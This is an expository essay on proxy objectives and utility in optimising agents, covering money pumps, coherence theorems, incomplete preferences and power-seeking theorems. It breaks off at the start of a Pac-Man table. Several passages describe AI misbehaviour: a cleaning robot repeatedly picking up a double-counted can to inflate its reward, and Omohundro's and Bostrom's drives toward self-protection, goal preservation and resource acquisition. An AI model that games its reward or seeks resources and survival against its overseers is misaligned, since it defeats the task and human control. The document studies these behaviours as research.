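# Proxy objectives and resource-based measures of utility in optimising agents

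## What does it mean for a measure to stand in for a good?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of a good that is harder to measure. Schools raise test scores when the aim is education, and universities count citations when the aim is good research. Similarly, economists judge how much a person wants something by how much money she will pay for it. Both practices are now used in artificial intelligence. Developers train AI systems by scoring what they do, and researchers offer these systems choices and prices to find out what, if anything, they prefer. In all these cases the measure and the good can diverge, and how they diverge depends on what connected them in the first place.

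An agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. It optimises to the extent that it searches its available actions for the one that does best on some quantity. Decision theory, the study of what makes choices reasonable, usually represents that quantity with a utility function.

### Rankings and scales

A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers represent preferences and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare any two outcomes and her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Someone who prefers tea to coffee,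 coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates transitivity. No numbers can represent these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher one than cocoa, and cocoa a higher one than tea.

An ordinal utility function records only a ranking, so any numbers in the same order work equally well. If a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 2 and 1. A ranking is enough when every action has a known result, but not under uncertainty. *Values*, a short guide to how theorists represent an agent's goals, gives an example in which going left keeps the world as it is and going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. Knowing that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad does not settle which way to go.

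Averaging the ranking numbers does not help either. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But the ranking stays the same if the top outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, and the second coin toss then averages 5 and looks better than the first.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using gambles to measure the distances between outcomes. Offer the traveller a choice between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery whose two prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. Bangkok then sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1,

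u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The method assumes that the traveller values lotteries in this way, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which further conditions on her preferences guarantee that she does.

Another analyst might prefer a scale from 1 to 5. Bangkok would then get 4, and the two functions would be related by u′ = 4u + 1. The encyclopedia calls such functions "unique only up to positive linear transformation", which means that one may only multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Differences between the numbers are now meaningful, because the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale.

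Because the zero and unit are chosen freely, an outcome has no absolute utility, only a position relative to other outcomes, and two people's utilities can't be compared without further assumptions. Two travellers might give identical answers about every possible lottery, though one longs for Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two options. A utility function is also an idealisation. According to *Values*, most agents represent their goals in some other way, so saying that an agent has a utility function usually means that its preferences fit one well enough for the description to be useful.

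### Targets and proxies, ends and means

The target is the good that someone wants, and the proxy is the measure that an agent optimises, or an observer reads, in its place. People often choose a proxy because it is convenient. *Building less-flawed metrics*, an analysis of how measurement systems fail, cites the physicist J. E. Hirsch, who recommended his h-index of a scientist's contributions partly because anyone could compute it by sorting a database of papers by citations. Nutrition researchers ask people what they eat because the answers are easy to collect, although they are inaccurate and easy to falsify.

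A proxy may also be needed because the good cannot be observed in time. A journal would like to know whether other scientists will be able to replicate a study, but *Proxyeconomics*, a theory of competition based on proxies, points out that editors must decide whether to accept it before anyone knows. Competition makes matters worse because competitors start aiming at the proxy itself. The result is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its worth as a measure once it becomes a target.

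Some proxies are also steps toward their targets, so it helps to distinguish terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they lead to something else. Philosophers similarly distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, perhaps because this brings them pleasure. Repeating the question eventually leads to something that is good in its own right, from which the earlier items derive their goodness.

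Money never comes last in such a string. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* observes that money has no value once it stops being a means of getting something else. But an agent can want something for its own sake even if it isn't good in itself. A miser, for example, can have money as a terminal goal.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, has a precise version of the distinction between ends and means. At each step, the program is in some state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. Its environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Reward indicates what is good immediately. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook, defines the value of a state as roughly the total reward the program can expect to accumulate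 from that state onward.

Suppose holding a concert ticket brings a reward of 0, because a slip of paper gives no pleasure in itself. Hearing the concert brings a reward of 10, and nothing else brings any reward. The concert goes ahead with probability 0.9. For someone who means to attend, having the ticket has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though its reward is 0. The morning after the concert, the ticket's reward is still 0, but its value has fallen to 0 too.

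The general formula, in a slightly simplified notation, is

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …].

Here s is the current state, R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next reward is not discounted, so the ticket's value is 9 if the concert is one step away. If the concert is two steps away and γ is 0.9, the value falls to 8.1. Value also depends on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so the ticket has a value of 0 for someone who will stay at home regardless.

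Rewards are primary in this scheme because without them there would be no values to estimate. But Sutton and Barto stress that a sensible agent chooses actions by value. An agent that queues for a ticket gives up small rewards elsewhere because of what the ticket leads to, so value explains its behaviour and immediate reward does not.

### Three ways of standing in

Dollars can stand in for a good in three ways, and each can fail differently. A charity's cash is a means of buying meals. The profit a trading program has made by the end of a test indicates how well it traded. A dealer can estimate how much a collector wants a painting from the most the collector would pay for it.

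A resource, such as the charity's cash, energy or computing power, is something an agent can hold and spend to bring about many different outcomes. It stops tracking the good it stands in for when its holder cannot turn it into that good. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen imagined two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Equal incomes would leave them far from equally well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) develops a more concrete case from the same lecture. A person who must spend much of her money on a wheelchair to get around has less left for everything else than an able-bodied person with the same income. Writers in this tradition use "conversion factors" to mean the personal, social and environmental conditions that govern what people can do with what they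 have. Sen's "half as much" assumes that utility can be compared between people, which the lottery method alone does not allow. The wheelchair case does not need this assumption, because the difference lies in what each person can do.

A reward signal is meant to indicate whether the agent has done its task. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and receives a reward of +1 for each. The signal fails when the reward can rise without the task getting done. This can happen because the designer has rewarded the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if doing so loses the game. It can also happen because the measuring device is faulty. If the can counter registers one can twice, the reward rises without the office getting any cleaner.

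Reward is a proxy for what the designer had in mind, although in the formal theory it defines the agent's task. The theory also assumes that the computation of reward lies outside the agent's boundary, so the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This assumption may not hold for an actual grader, the process that scores a model's outputs.

An elicited preference score is an observer's estimate, inferred from what an agent says or chooses. It goes wrong when the observer misunderstands the reasons behind those statements or choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream. Both explanations lead to the same choice,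 so the assistant can't learn which is true by recording the choice more carefully.

How serious this is depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists take preferences to be just choices, or dispositions to choose. On that view, Alice does prefer vegetables, and the assistant's record of her preference between the two dishes is correct. It also follows that she can compare any two options, since she must pick one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain choices. A choice is then evidence of a preference, and an agent may have no settled view about some pairs of options. Even the economists' view does not help the assistant much, because to decide what to cook tomorrow it needs to know why Alice chose as she did.

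### An objective or an instrument

People either give an agent a proxy as its objective, so that the agent acts to increase it, or use a proxy to find out what an agent wants. A proxy can be good enough for one use and unfit for the other.

Suppose the robot's counter works perfectly except for one dented can, which it always registers twice. If the robot picks up each can only once, the counter gives an excellent estimate of the day's total, off by at most one can. But if we train the robot to raise the count, and it can drop cans and pick them up again, it gets the highest count by finding the dented can and picking it up all day. The counter's flaw hasn't changed, but training now rewards the robot for exploiting it.

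A measure used as an instrument must support the comparisons that the observer wants to make. A ranking, for example, does not show how much more an agent wants one thing than another. A price is expressed in units, but it measures strength of preference only if the buyer and the other things the money could buy meet certain conditions.

Many AI systems involve both uses in sequence. In reward learning, developers use people's choices as an instrument to infer a reward function that would explain them, and that function becomes the objective an agent is trained to maximise. Marklund and colleagues argue that common versions of this method tend to give high reward to states from which a person expects good things later, even when the states offer nothing at the time. In the concert example, the method would assign the ticket itself a reward close to 9 because someone queued for it. An agent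 trained on that figure could do well by getting her more and more tickets, whether or not she ever heard any music.

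## When can a resource measure how much an agent wants something?

Paying for one thing leaves less money for everything else, so a diner who pays a dollar to swap her pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one presumably prefers mushroom. Decision theorists build on this observation to try to show that an agent that does not waste money must rank outcomes consistently, and perhaps must have a utility function.

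### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose the diner will pay $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. A waiter who knows this offers her the three swaps in turn. She accepts each one, ends with the pepperoni pizza she started with, and is $3 poorer. Since her tastes have not changed, the waiter can begin again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

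The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to her was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. If she had refused every swap, she would have the same pizza and three more dollars.

If she never pays for a series of swaps that returns her to the topping she started with, we can write the toppings in a line so that she only pays to move to the right. Say she pays to swap pepperoni for mushroom and mushroom for anchovy, but would not pay to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The line is then pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and numbering them 1, 2 and 3 gives her an ordinal utility function. This assumes that she has a view about every pair of toppings, an assumption that will be important later.

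We learn more from how much she will pay than from which swaps she will pay for. Suppose she would pay at most $2 to go from pepperoni to mushroom and at most $3 to go from mushroom to anchovy. If a dollar matters equally to her throughout, her limit for going straight from pepperoni to anchovy should be $5. If it were only $4, she would accept a little over $4 to go back from anchovy to pepperoni. The waiter could then charge her just under $5 for the two steps, pay her just over $4 to return, and keep almost $1 every round. She avoids this loss only if her prices add up, and prices that add up place the toppings on a scale, with pepperoni at 0, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 5.

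*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a philosopher's book-length defence of such arguments, concedes that a diner can avoid the simple pump if she foresees the later swaps. She knows that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead her back to pepperoni. She therefore stops at mushroom, having paid $1 for a pizza she likes better.

But the waiter can change the order of his offers. He starts by asking for $1 to go away and leave her with her pepperoni. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for anchovy at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer her mushroom. She reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers mushroom to pepperoni. She would therefore accept anchovy at the second offer, because she prefers it to the mushroom she would otherwise end up with. So if she refuses to pay, she will end up with anchovy, and she would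 rather pay $1 to keep her pepperoni. She pays, although she could have kept the pepperoni for nothing by turning down all three offers.

### Prices for someone who does not care about money

The argument applies even if the agent does not value money for its own sake. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three.

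If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives with less money by choosing differently. He avoids every mistake of this kind only if his choices fit some price per life, such as $500,000, so that he accepts every option that costs less per life and refuses every option that costs more. His choices can fit such a price even if he finds the idea repugnant and never thinks of one. If none of his options cost between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices may fit any price in that range. The rule holds strictly only for options that are small relative to his budget, because a very large project may save lives cheaply but cost more than he has. Dollars still measure how he trades lives against each other, because a dollar he spends in one ward is unavailable in another.

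Other goods can serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky describes a trader who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades.

Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle about gambles by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and you get nothing if it lands heads. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin lands tails, another penny to switch back.

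It is not a mistake in itself to take the certain million, although the gamble pays $4.5 million on average. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the gamble is better when

0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million),

that is, when the extra $4 million adds more than a ninth of what the first million adds. People can reasonably differ about that. But the coin toss halves both sides of the inequality, so whatever answer someone gives, it should be the same for both pairs.

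Yudkowsky presents these cases as intuitive demonstrations and relies on a family of "coherence theorems" for the proofs. Critics dispute whether those theorems support his conclusions.

### The measuring stick problem

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so a sceptic could defend the diner who goes in circles. Perhaps she is maximising a function that gives 1 to the exact series of swaps she made and 0 to any other. By the same reasoning, a rock maximises the utility of staying where it is.

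John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that coherence arguments are non-trivial only because they specify a resource in advance. Once we decide that money is the resource and toppings are the outcomes, the diner's loss of $3 implies that either she has no utility function over toppings, or having more money with the same topping is no better for her. She may still have a utility function over something else, such as her history of swaps, but the argument is only about toppings.

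Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility" and attributes two properties to it. More of it is better, all else equal, so the diner's $3 is a loss. Amounts also add across decisions, as lengths do when laid end to end, so three payments of $1 make $3. Time might serve as well as money. Yudkowsky notes that anyone who objects to counting the penny can count the minutes the diner spends passing slices around.

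The resource is obvious in a restaurant. It is also fairly easy to choose in biology, where a researcher could treat energy as the resource and test whether a bacterium swimming towards food wastes it. Wentworth's measuring stick problem, which is unsolved, is to find a program that could identify the resources in a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. A solution would help to find agents in a physical system without first assuming where they are.

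We can look for a resource that an agent can exchange for many things it wants and never minds having more of, but only if we already know which part of the world is the agent and what it wants. Agents with very different goals also tend to want the same few things, such as energy. This is a good reason to expect that resources suitable for measuring how much an agent wants something exist, but it does not tell us how to recognise one.

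Wentworth guesses that resources connect otherwise separate decisions. For example, a household's choices of dinner and heating affect each other mainly through the bank balance they both draw on. To plan the heating, the family needs to know how much money is left, but not what it ate. If we could detect such narrow connections in an arbitrary system, the quantities that pass through them might be its resources, though this idea is so far only a sketch.

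### The same 100 dollars

Even where the resource is obvious, a unit of it may not always be worth the same amount of utility. An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many, a pattern that economists call diminishing marginal utility. A common model of it is

u(w) = ln w,

where w is the agent's wealth and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, equal percentage changes in wealth make equal differences to utility. Suppose the agent is considering a holiday that would add 0.105 to her utility however rich she was.

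| Wealth | Utility lost by paying $100 | Most she would pay for the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | ln(1,000/900) ≈ 0.105 | about $100 |
| $100,000 | ln(100,000/99,900) ≈ 0.001 | about $10,000 |

At the lower wealth, $100 represents about 105 times as much utility. An observer who compared only the prices would conclude that the agent wanted the holiday a hundred times more after getting rich, although she wants it exactly as much as before.

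If the observer knows the curve and the agent's wealth, he can correct for this. Let p be the most she will pay. At that price, the holiday's benefit g just makes up for the utility of the money, so

g = ln w − ln(w − p).

A limit of $5,000 at a wealth of $100,000 gives g ≈ 0.051. A limit of $100 at a wealth of $1,000 gives g ≈ 0.105, so the lower limit indicates the stronger want.

The observer can find the curve with the lottery method of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent with logarithmic utility is indifferent between ending up with $10,000 for certain and tossing a fair coin to end up with either $1,000 or $100,000, because ln 10,000 is halfway between ln 1,000 and ln 100,000. The coin toss averages $50,500, so an agent who valued every dollar equally would much prefer the toss.

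The correction assumes that the holiday's benefit does not depend on her wealth, which may be false if being richer lets her afford a better hotel. It also works only for comparing an agent with herself, not for comparing a poor person with a rich one.

For some purposes no correction is necessary. At any given wealth, the agent will pay more for what she wants more, so the prices she will pay still rank her options correctly. And if the sums are small relative to her wealth, as with pizza, each dollar is worth nearly the same to her, so adding those prices gives a nearly correct total.

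### Rivals and neighbours

More of a resource is better for an agent only if the agent controls it. When two firms are bidding for the same site, a firm is worse off if its rival has an extra million dollars. An observer who counted both firms' money together would find that the firm sometimes wants the total to be larger and sometimes smaller. It makes more sense to count only the money the firm controls, but this again raises the question of what counts as part of the agent. For example, it is unclear whether to include money held by a subsidiary or by an ally who may defect.

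People may also care how their wealth compares with that of others. Suppose a woman wants above all to be richer than her neighbours, and someone offers a deal that gives her $1,000 and each of them $5,000. She refuses because the deal would leave her $4,000 worse off relative to each neighbour. An observer who records only her own balance would see her give up $1,000 for nothing. "More is better, all else equal" still holds for her if "all else" includes the neighbours' wealth, so her dollars can measure how much she wants something, but only in trades that don't change that wealth.

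### Hidden state and markets

An agent's choices may also depend on something the observer cannot see. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. His preferences look contradictory if we consider only the cities, but not if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. Similarly, a bookmaker who changes her odds after a private tip wastes nothing, but observers cannot see why her prices moved.

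Wentworth's main example is a financial market. A market's behaviour depends on who holds the wealth, which depends on the market's past. The market as a whole may therefore not have a utility function, even though markets are the standard example of a system from which it is hard to extract free money.

Two traders have $100 between them in a market where tea and coffee both cost $1 a packet. One spends all his money on tea and the other spends all hers on coffee. If the tea drinker has $90, together they buy 90 packets of tea and 10 of coffee. If he has $10, they buy 10 of tea and 90 of coffee. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, and neither trader wastes any money.

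A single shopper who was indifferent between the two baskets could behave this way, but one extra packet of coffee would then make her swap the tea-heavy basket for the other one. That swap will not happen in the market, because the tea drinker would lose 80 packets and has no reason to agree. An extra packet of tea will not bring about the reverse swap either.

Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single imagined consumer whose preferences would explain what the whole market does. Wentworth suggests thinking of it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. He shows that, with finitely many outcomes, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee of this kind. A market price reflects what people want, weighted by what they can spend. If money passes from coffee drinkers to tea drinkers, the price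 of tea may rise even though nobody wants tea more than before.

### Must a capable agent have a utility function?

The market seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a system which wastes nothing must have a utility function. AI safety researchers had often attributed this idea to coherence theorems, writing that any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and argued that none of them establishes this.

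The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity, which rules out circles among other things;
- independence, which the Allais choices violate;
- continuity, which rules out outcomes so good or bad that no probability, however small, could offset them.

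This theorem does not involve dominated strategies, and neither does a similar one by Leonard Savage. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

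The answer therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must waste something. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two equal piles of cash, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, but she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg.

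Because of the gap, her preferences allow her to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. This is a money pump, since she ends up with something worse than she started with. Thornley points out that nothing forces her to make these swaps. She can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down, so after giving up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar.

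If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades she will be offered, this rule never makes her act against her preferences. It could do so only if all her options were worse than one she had already refused, but she would have foreseen this and not refused that option.

Some critics replied that a theorem can assume completeness and still be a coherence theorem, and that it is fairly easy to prove that an agent safe from money pumps has no cyclic preferences. Thornley agrees about cyclic preferences, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as a coherence theorem, while the dispute about completeness is more substantive.

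### Can an agent stick to its refusals?

*Money-Pump Arguments* argues against the kind of rule Thornley relies on. When the woman chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the original egg is no longer available. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent should consider only what she can still get, since a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. If she reasons this way, she can't be sure of refusing the bad swap, so she has to take precautions, and a dealer can make her pay for them.

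Suppose she holds the egg. A dealer offers to leave her alone if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he will ask for $2 instead, then offer to swap his album for her egg, and finally offer the album for the egg plus $1. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She might accept or refuse the final offer. Refusing the even swap just before it would therefore risk paying $1 for the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the swap. She might also accept or refuse the $2 offer, because she has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2. To avoid the risk of paying $2, she pays $1 at the start. She could have kept the egg without paying anything by refusing all four offers.

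If she follows Thornley's rule, she knows that she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it for free, so she needs no precautions. The rule relies on past refusals, and Gustafsson has a reasonable case that these give her no reason to act once the refused option has gone. But his conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the AI safety argument is a prediction about what capable machines will be like. A machine that remembers what it has refused and acts on the memory would avoid the loss, even if Gustafsson is right that past refusals give it no reason to act.

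*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises this answer. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and avoids any that are worse than an alternative it had earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

Petersen shows that the rule never fills all the gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent does not foresee all its future options. No gaps close if no new options appear, and some always remain if they do, so the agent does not end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will arrive, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

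An agent may also have positive reasons not to maximise expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. An agent with limited time and computing power may do better by its own standards with a cruder decision method.

### Contracts that close the gaps

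Wentworth himself changed his mind about markets and gave a different reply. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had objected in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that a system with path-dependent preferences will pass up free valuables. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) turns this objection into an argument that such systems have an incentive to complete their preferences.

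John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 100 lunches they are offered 10 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, and refuse them all.

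They could sign a contract instead. John gives up his veto on the 10 offers, and David gives up his on a random half of the 20. They now eat 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 10 more pepperoni pizzas and, on average, the same number of anchovy pizzas. John loses 10 units of utility on the offers he used to veto and gains 20 on the others. David gains 20 on the offers John used to veto and loses 10 on the others, so each is 10 units better off.

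Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever preferences have gaps that no utility function can represent, a randomised contract of this kind moves probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The contracting stops only when the system acts like a single utility maximiser. If economists are right that real markets have no representative agent, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

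The argument requires that contracts be enforceable and that the parties roughly agree on how likely each offer is. The paper presents it as an intuitive case that still needs rigorous treatment. It is also weaker where choices are irreversible. For example, if a rescue boat has room for only one of two castaways, neither will give up his place for a later favour.

Thornley's main objection is that John and David are short-sighted, since they judge each swap as if it were the last. An agent that looks ahead will accept anchovy when it knows it can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, and it can do this without completing its preferences. If an agent cannot look ahead, it will not notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change.

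Thornley accepts that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences can be useful when a far-sighted designer or a training process shapes the agent, at least if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. But a designer may want to leave gaps in the agent's preferences. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for preference gaps than trading is. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The boxes offered the same chances before, so the left one now seems better. Yet however the coin landed, the woman has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody, 2019) defends the principle that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its alternative.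 Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that respects this principle will violate transitivity, and that the money pump against intransitive preferences is the more serious one.

On balance, the arguments against circular preferences are much stronger than the arguments against incomplete ones. An agent that competes for a resource and keeps spending it to return to where it started will lose to one that does not. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by following a simple rule. So an observer may expect a capable agent's preferences not to be circular, but should not assume that there is a single exchange rate between any two things it wants.

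### What a gap looks like in prices

A gap shows up when the woman is offered trades in both directions. She might want $500 on top of the album before she would give up the egg, and $500 on top of the egg before she would give up the album. No single price would make her willing to trade both ways, and an observer who offered only one of the trades would mistake her reluctance for a preference for the item she has.

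If an agent has to choose between two options that she cannot compare, her choice hides the fact that she cannot compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, since the people who compare two answers usually have to pick one and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. It adds that forcing someone to choose can make her look less rational than she is. Researchers who elicit prices or choices from language models face the same problem.

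Economists have looked for better ways to measure preferences. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, along with elicitation schemes that give the agent an incentive to reveal that incompleteness truthfully.

The test of adding a dollar also needs care. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out which rationality conditions an agent must satisfy before such a test reveals a gap in its preferences. Gustafsson's book describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump. An extra lump may therefore fail to change her choice even though she has a view about every pair of cups.

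## Why would agents with different goals want the same resources?

Money is useful to a robot that only wants to win at chess, because it can buy chess books, lessons and extra computing power. Money would also help a robot that only wants to cure a disease. If some resources help with nearly every goal, an observer can predict something about an agent without knowing what it wants or offering it any trades.

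The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", such as drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. A drive in his sense is a tendency a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it, not an urge like hunger.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. If that is right, a machine's intelligence tells us little about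 its terminal goals, and we may have to predict its behaviour from instrumental goals alone.

If the thesis is true, we can treat control of resources as a rough measure of how well an agent can expect to achieve its goals. Whatever a stranger wants, she will probably get more of it with $1 million than with $1,000. As with prices, we can use this measure only to compare her prospects at different levels of wealth, not to compare her with a poorer neighbour.

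### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea precise for reinforcement learning. They fix an environment's states and actions but leave open which states carry which rewards. The power of a state is then how well an agent starting there could do on average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

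R is a reward function, which gives each state a reward. V\*(s), the optimal value, is the value of state s to an agent that follows the best policy for R. γ is still the discount rate, but E now averages over the reward functions that the observer considers possible.

Turner and colleagues count R(s), the reward of s, as part of the value of s. They then subtract it because the agent is already in s and can't change that. What remains is γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₁ is the reward of the next state. The weights γ, γ², … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. Without this rescaling, the sum would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

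Suppose a traveller will settle permanently in the next town she reaches. From the western junction she can reach only one town, and from the eastern junction she can reach any of three. We know nothing about her tastes, so we let each town's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once she settles, she gets her town's reward at every step, so that reward is also her average future reward.

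At the western junction she must take what she gets, which averages 0.5. At the eastern junction she picks the best of three. The best of n towns has a reward below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so its average is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

For three towns this is 0.75. It rises to 0.9 for nine towns and 0.99 for 99, so each extra option matters less, much as an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many.

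The definition does not solve the measuring stick problem, because someone has to specify the states and actions before calculating an average. It also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

Turner and colleagues therefore define another version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find. Their example has five final states, and an agent can reach two of them only by finding the one action, among an astronomical number, that leads to each. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that acts blindly averages 1/2. An agent that knows everything except the two hidden actions can choose the best of the other three states and averages 3/4, and one that knows everything averages 5/6. The value of options, like that of income in Sen's wheelchair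 case, depends on what their holder can do with them.

The best action can lead to less power than an alternative. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, an airport has connections to more places than a bus stop, but someone going to the next village should go to the bus stop.

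### Counting reward functions

The figures of 0.5 and 0.75 depend on the assumption that rewards are independent and uniform. The main theorems avoid this assumption by taking any reward function and considering all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

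| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
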